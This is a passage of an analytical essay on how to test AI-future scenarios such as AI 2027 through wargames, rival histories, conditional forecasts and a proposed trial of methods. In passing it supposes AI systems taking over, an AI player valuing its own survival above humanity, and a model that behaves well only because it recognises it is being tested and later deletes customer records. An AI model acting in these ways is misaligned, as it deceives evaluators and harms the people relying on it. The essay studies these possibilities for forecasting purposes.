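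Kokotajlo told Sun that developers should remove AI 2027 from their training data but should not trust any model that would take over because it had read the story. He compared such a model to a rocket with raccoons living in its machinery. Engineers should take the raccoons out, but astronauts still shouldn't board. He is right that removing the story would not make a badly designed model safe. But if companies release such models anyway, even a small extra risk matters, and adding examples of good behaviour to the training data may reduce it without much loss of ability. In the experiment, models trained with these examples scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests.

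### Warnings that prevent what they describe

A scenario could also make its own ending less likely. Kokotajlo compared keeping quiet about AI's dangers to saying nothing on a bus heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver would accelerate. He would rather speak up and hope the driver brakes.

A warning that people act on is hard to judge, because if the disaster doesn't happen, some may conclude that there was never any danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an author is right about a danger. If the author is right, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if nobody acts and 20 percent if people do. If the author is wrong, there will be no disaster either way.

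If the disaster doesn't happen and nobody acted, the reader should lower the probability that the author was right from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If people did act, the probability should fall only to about 44 percent. A grader therefore has to find out what people did, as well as whether the disaster happened.

Authors can abuse this reasoning, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the outcome. To support that claim, they need to identify an action that was large enough to matter and that people would probably not have taken without the warning. For example, it would be far-fetched to credit AI 2027 with stopping the merger it predicted between China's AI projects.

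A self-fulfilling story creates the opposite error. If AI 2027 helped companies raise money for data centres, some of its accuracy about data centres would result from its own influence. Kokotajlo's view that it made little difference to fundraising therefore protects its record as a forecast. But if the story can't persuade investors to spend more, he needs a reason to think it can persuade governments to slow down. He might argue that governments have thought less about AI than investors have, so a warning is more likely to change their minds.

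## How can an exercise be designed to test a story rather than confirm it?

An exercise tests a story only if the story can turn out differently from what its author expected. An author working alone decides how every government and company reacts, so surprises are rare. Designers can give those decisions to independent players, ask people who disagree to write rival histories, or turn the story into forecasts that events can contradict. The designers' assumptions can still influence the result through the rules, the choice of authors or the wording of the questions.

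### Players who make their own decisions

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about a race to build very advanced AI. One of its designers, Shahar Avin, had surveyed ways of exploring AI's future. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a reprint of that survey, he notes that predictions by experts from a single field tend to do poorly, partly because each sees only part of the problem. He thought realistic role-play was among the more promising alternatives.

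Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides where to direct its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together. Research follows a fixed "technology tree" that shows which earlier advances each new one depends on. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours.

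*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually advanced faster than governments could regulate them. Teams often stole one another's AI secrets, and victims frequently found out only near the end. Governments that tried to negotiate late in the game usually failed to reach a satisfactory deal. Games tended to end better when teams cooperated and paused before building the most advanced AI.

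Some of these results came partly from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and the players' choices meant that governments seldom acted early enough. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it might be fast. Real progress was later closer to the game's pace than to their estimates, but the rules prevented any group of players from discovering a slow takeoff.

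A dice roll decides the ending of nearly every game, usually even when the teams have made and kept a safety agreement. The share of games that end in catastrophe therefore depends partly on the odds the designers chose.

The players also brought their own assumptions. Most were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing a Western country. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. Players acting as China tended to prioritize AI safety, but this may reflect their own views more than how China would act.

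Facilitators can also steer players without meaning to. Many players resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this resistance could be a realistic judgment or a failure of imagination. If a facilitator always assumes it is a failure of imagination, players' objections can never count as evidence against the story. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and chose its lessons, which they acknowledge as a source of subjectivity.

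### Starting inside AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise begins further into its story, in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. According to the project's *About Us* page, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times, in four-hour sessions of 8 to 14 people. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions end in a world war.

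The AI Futures Project values the exercise because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, so nobody passes up an obvious advantage just to help the plot. But players can't question how the world reached the starting point of April 2027, so thirty sessions that end in superintelligence are little evidence that AI will reach that point on time.

The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one session, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A member of the AI 2027 team ran the game, and AI advanced at the speed given in the scenario. Dice determined the AI's values, which ranked its own survival above doing right by humanity. Adler points out that a human player can't think of everything a superintelligence would. The exercise could therefore make a takeover look harder than it would be, unless the facilitator compensates by letting weak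 plans succeed.

Changing one role can be more informative than repeating the same game. One player took part in two versions of the exercise. In the first, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't share its fears. The results suggest that a plan like the one in AI 2040 depends heavily on which country wants it, though two sessions are weak evidence, especially as Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

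The list of roles can also build in an assumption. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer, warns that making the United States and China the only states may presuppose conflict between them. One reader who had played two AI games complained that the results depended on quick decisions by the person running the game.

Designers could reduce these problems by publishing the rules and dice odds before play and recording every ruling the facilitator makes. They could also invite someone who doubts the story to run half the games. If the doubter's games end differently, the result depends on who runs them.

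Exercises run by other organisations provide a further check. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in a simulated crisis had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. This would be a serious warning for the testing law if officials could have demanded more information but didn't. If the exercise's rules gave them no way to demand it, the result only repeated an assumption built into the exercise.

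In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises they ran for RAND, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Participants' recommendations consistently depended on a few judgments, such as whether AI merely adds to biological threats or transforms them. Organisers should therefore ask about such judgments before play begins. Otherwise they can't tell whether a recommendation came from the game or from views the players already held.

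Intelligence Rising's organisers survey players before and after the game, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where Avin works. The facilitators' impression is that the game can change players' beliefs a great deal. But a large change isn't necessarily an improvement, since a persuasive game built on a false assumption would cause one too.

### Authors who disagree

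Players can change what happens in a story, but someone else has usually chosen its subject and starting point. A rival author can change those too. The AI Futures Project encourages rivals by offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to AI 2027, although it decides which alternatives are good enough.

A stricter version would give two people with opposed views the same task. Suppose Anna expects the testing law to work and Ben expects it to fail. They agree on a start date and a list of facts. Before writing, each records probabilities for the same ten questions, such as whether an approved model will cause serious harm by 2030. They then write their histories separately, exchange them, criticise each other's weakest steps, and record their probabilities again.

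If Anna and Ben both become more confident in their original views, writing their own stories has probably persuaded them. If their probabilities move closer together, they may have learned from each other, or they may just be compromising. They should therefore write down which event or argument caused each change.

They then look for the first date on which an outsider could tell their stories apart. In both histories, evaluators approve a model in March 2028. In Ben's, the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, so the stories have already diverged, but nobody knows that yet. The first observable difference comes in June, when Ben's model starts deleting customers' records.

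Anna and Ben should also say how likely that difference is if each of them is right. Suppose such an incident has a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028 if Anna is right, and a 60 percent chance if Ben is right. An official who starts out thinking they are equally likely to be right should raise the chance that Ben is right to about 86 percent if the incident happens by then, and lower it to about 31 percent if it doesn't.

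Forecasters have tried similar cooperation without writing stories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. Together, they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Writing rival histories could help such groups find more questions, because each author has to describe the events that lead to the outcome.

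Two opponents can still share an assumption, for instance that the United States and China will race. A third author could start from a future that others have rejected. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. In one rejected group, the AI rivalry between the United States and China escalated even though AI could not yet greatly speed up AI research. The centre thought governments would be unlikely to give AI such high priority if it lacked that ability. Writing the most plausible history of that future would test the centre's reason for discarding it.

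### Forecasts that depend on a signpost

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some earlier event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute combined such forecasts into "conditional trees". A tree starts with a distant question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and branches at earlier events that would change the answer.

In a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. One was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction under different answers. The institute found that the average question from the trees with an answer due in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting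 websites.

That is encouraging evidence for the interviews, but the comparison was fairly easy to win, because people may follow a question about the next AI model out of interest, without expecting it to reveal much about extinction. "Informative" also meant that the answer would change the superforecasters' estimates, which could themselves be wrong. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened ten questions to public forecasting.

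The same method can test a story about the testing law. Suppose an official gives the law a 20 percent chance of failing by 2032. The signpost is that a company launches a model in 2028 despite the evaluators' unresolved objection. The official gives this launch a 30 percent chance and thinks that, if it happens, the law's chance of failing rises to 40 percent.

Those three numbers determine a fourth. If *x* is the chance of failure when no such launch happens, then:

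0.20 = (0.30 × 0.40) + (0.70 × *x*)

*x* = 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 0.114, or about 11 percent

If the official instead says that the chance of failure stays at 20 percent without the launch, the estimates contradict one another, because they imply an overall chance of 26 percent rather than 20. The estimate must fall without a launch if it would rise with one.

Forecasters can measure how much the signpost would tell them in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For an event with probability *p*, the uncertainty is:

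H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance that the law fails | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signpost is known | – | 20% | 0.722 bits |
| A company defies the evaluators | 30% | 40% | 0.971 bits |
| No company defies them | 70% | 11.4% | 0.513 bits |

The expected uncertainty afterwards is (0.30 × 0.971) + (0.70 × 0.513) = 0.650 bits. The signpost reduces uncertainty by about 0.07 bits on average, a tenth of the original amount. If a company does defy the evaluators, uncertainty rises, because 40 percent is closer to an even chance than 20 percent, but the official has still learned something important.

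The calculation also gives planners a reason not to watch only for dramatic events. If the launch had a 2 percent chance instead of 30 percent, but would still raise the chance of failure to 40 percent, watching for it would reduce uncertainty by only about 0.003 bits on average. Planners might still watch for such an event if it would leave them time to prevent a disaster. Bits measure how much a signpost reveals, not the value of acting on it, so a signpost that provides 0.07 bits has no practical value if the government would do the same thing either way.

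### Can AI models supply the variety?

AI models could make all of these exercises faster to run. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), which appeared in a CIA publication, describes Snow Globe, a system in which models can play roles in open-ended war games alongside people or against them. Intelligence Rising's facilitators took four years to run 43 games. With AI players, a team could run hundreds in a day, changing one rule each time.

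But hundreds of games played by copies of one model aren't hundreds of independent opinions. An assumption built into the model, such as that China will reject every treaty, will probably appear in most of the games. In early experiments with a scripted war game, off-the-shelf models also reasoned poorly, invented facts and broke the rules. Those models are now out of date, but designers should still check a sample of games by hand.

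Researchers have started to test whether models can identify the events that matter. *CruxBench* (2026) asks models to write yes-or-no questions that would help predict a more distant outcome. It scores each question by comparing a forecasting website's forecast of that outcome just before the answer became known with its forecast afterwards. This is a better test than asking the model whether its questions are good, but it can only measure the effect of the answer that occurred. If no company defied the evaluators, the forecast might fall from 20 to 11 percent, and nobody would see whether a launch would really have raised it to 40. Other news on the same day could also move the forecast, so researchers need many questions to judge a model fairly.

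Models can also criticise the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent checks whether further research could improve a forecast, whether the outcome is uncertain, and whether the answer will be public by the deadline. "A model is secretly deceiving its developers by 2028" would fail the last check, but "a company publishes evidence that its model deceived its developers" could pass.

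The evidence on variety is indirect. Repeated forecasts by the same model added something in Reber and colleagues' study, but that doesn't show whether a model asked for 20 future histories would write 20 different plots or repeat one story about a race with China under different names.

To check how varied a model's histories are, a team could collect 20 histories of the testing law from the model and 20 from people, remove names and differences in writing style, and ask a reader who doesn't know which came from the model to list the turning points in each. If the model's histories contain 15 distinct turning points and the people's contain 40, the model's histories mostly repeat one another. A turning point that appears only in the model's histories is worth keeping if experts find it plausible, because implausible turning points would also raise the count.

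### A trial of three methods

Researchers could compare a premortem, a future history and a plain list of risks by having teams use each one to examine the same AI strategy. They could write two versions of the testing law, each with eight provisions. In the first version, four provisions would have serious faults, such as covering only "released" models or starting evaluators' training two years late. In the second, those four would be sound and the other four faulty. A team that criticises everything would criticise as many sound provisions as faulty ones.

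The researchers would recruit 192 teams of three people who work on policy or technology. They would randomly assign 64 teams to each method and, within each method, half the teams to each version. Every team would get the same background papers and two hours. All participants would write alone before talking, so that any difference between the methods couldn't be due to private writing.

The premortem teams would learn that the law had failed by 2032 and explain why. The future-history teams would write a dated account from 2027 to 2032 without being told the ending. The remaining teams would list the law's risks. All the teams would then revise the law on a limited budget, so they would have to choose which changes mattered most.

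An editor would turn every team's work into a plain list of claims before judges saw it, because a dated story would reveal which method the team had used. The researchers would publish their main measure in advance, which would be the number of faulty provisions a team repaired minus the number of sound ones it changed unnecessarily. With 64 teams for each method, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two methods.

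| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Better plan (main measure) | Faulty provisions repaired, minus sound provisions changed unnecessarily |
| Assumptions found | Load-bearing assumptions that judges rate as both important and plausible |
| Timing | Faults repaired that involve events happening in the wrong order or too late |
| Justified doubt | Whether confidence falls more for faulty provisions than for sound ones |
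| Calibration | Brier scores on 20 related questions with answers within a year, recorded before and after the exercise |
| Blame | Share of causes within the government's control |
| Persuasiveness | How far each team's original text changes the forecasts of readers who took no part |

The timing measure would test whether future histories have an advantage because writing one requires putting events in order. The persuasiveness measure would show whether they also have a drawback. If future histories changed readers' forecasts the most without improving the plan or the teams' calibration, they would be better at convincing people than at finding faults. If the plain list did as well as the other methods on every measure, officials could use it instead of writing stories.

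Researchers can plant only faults they have already thought of, so the judges should also record any serious fault that a team finds but nobody planted.
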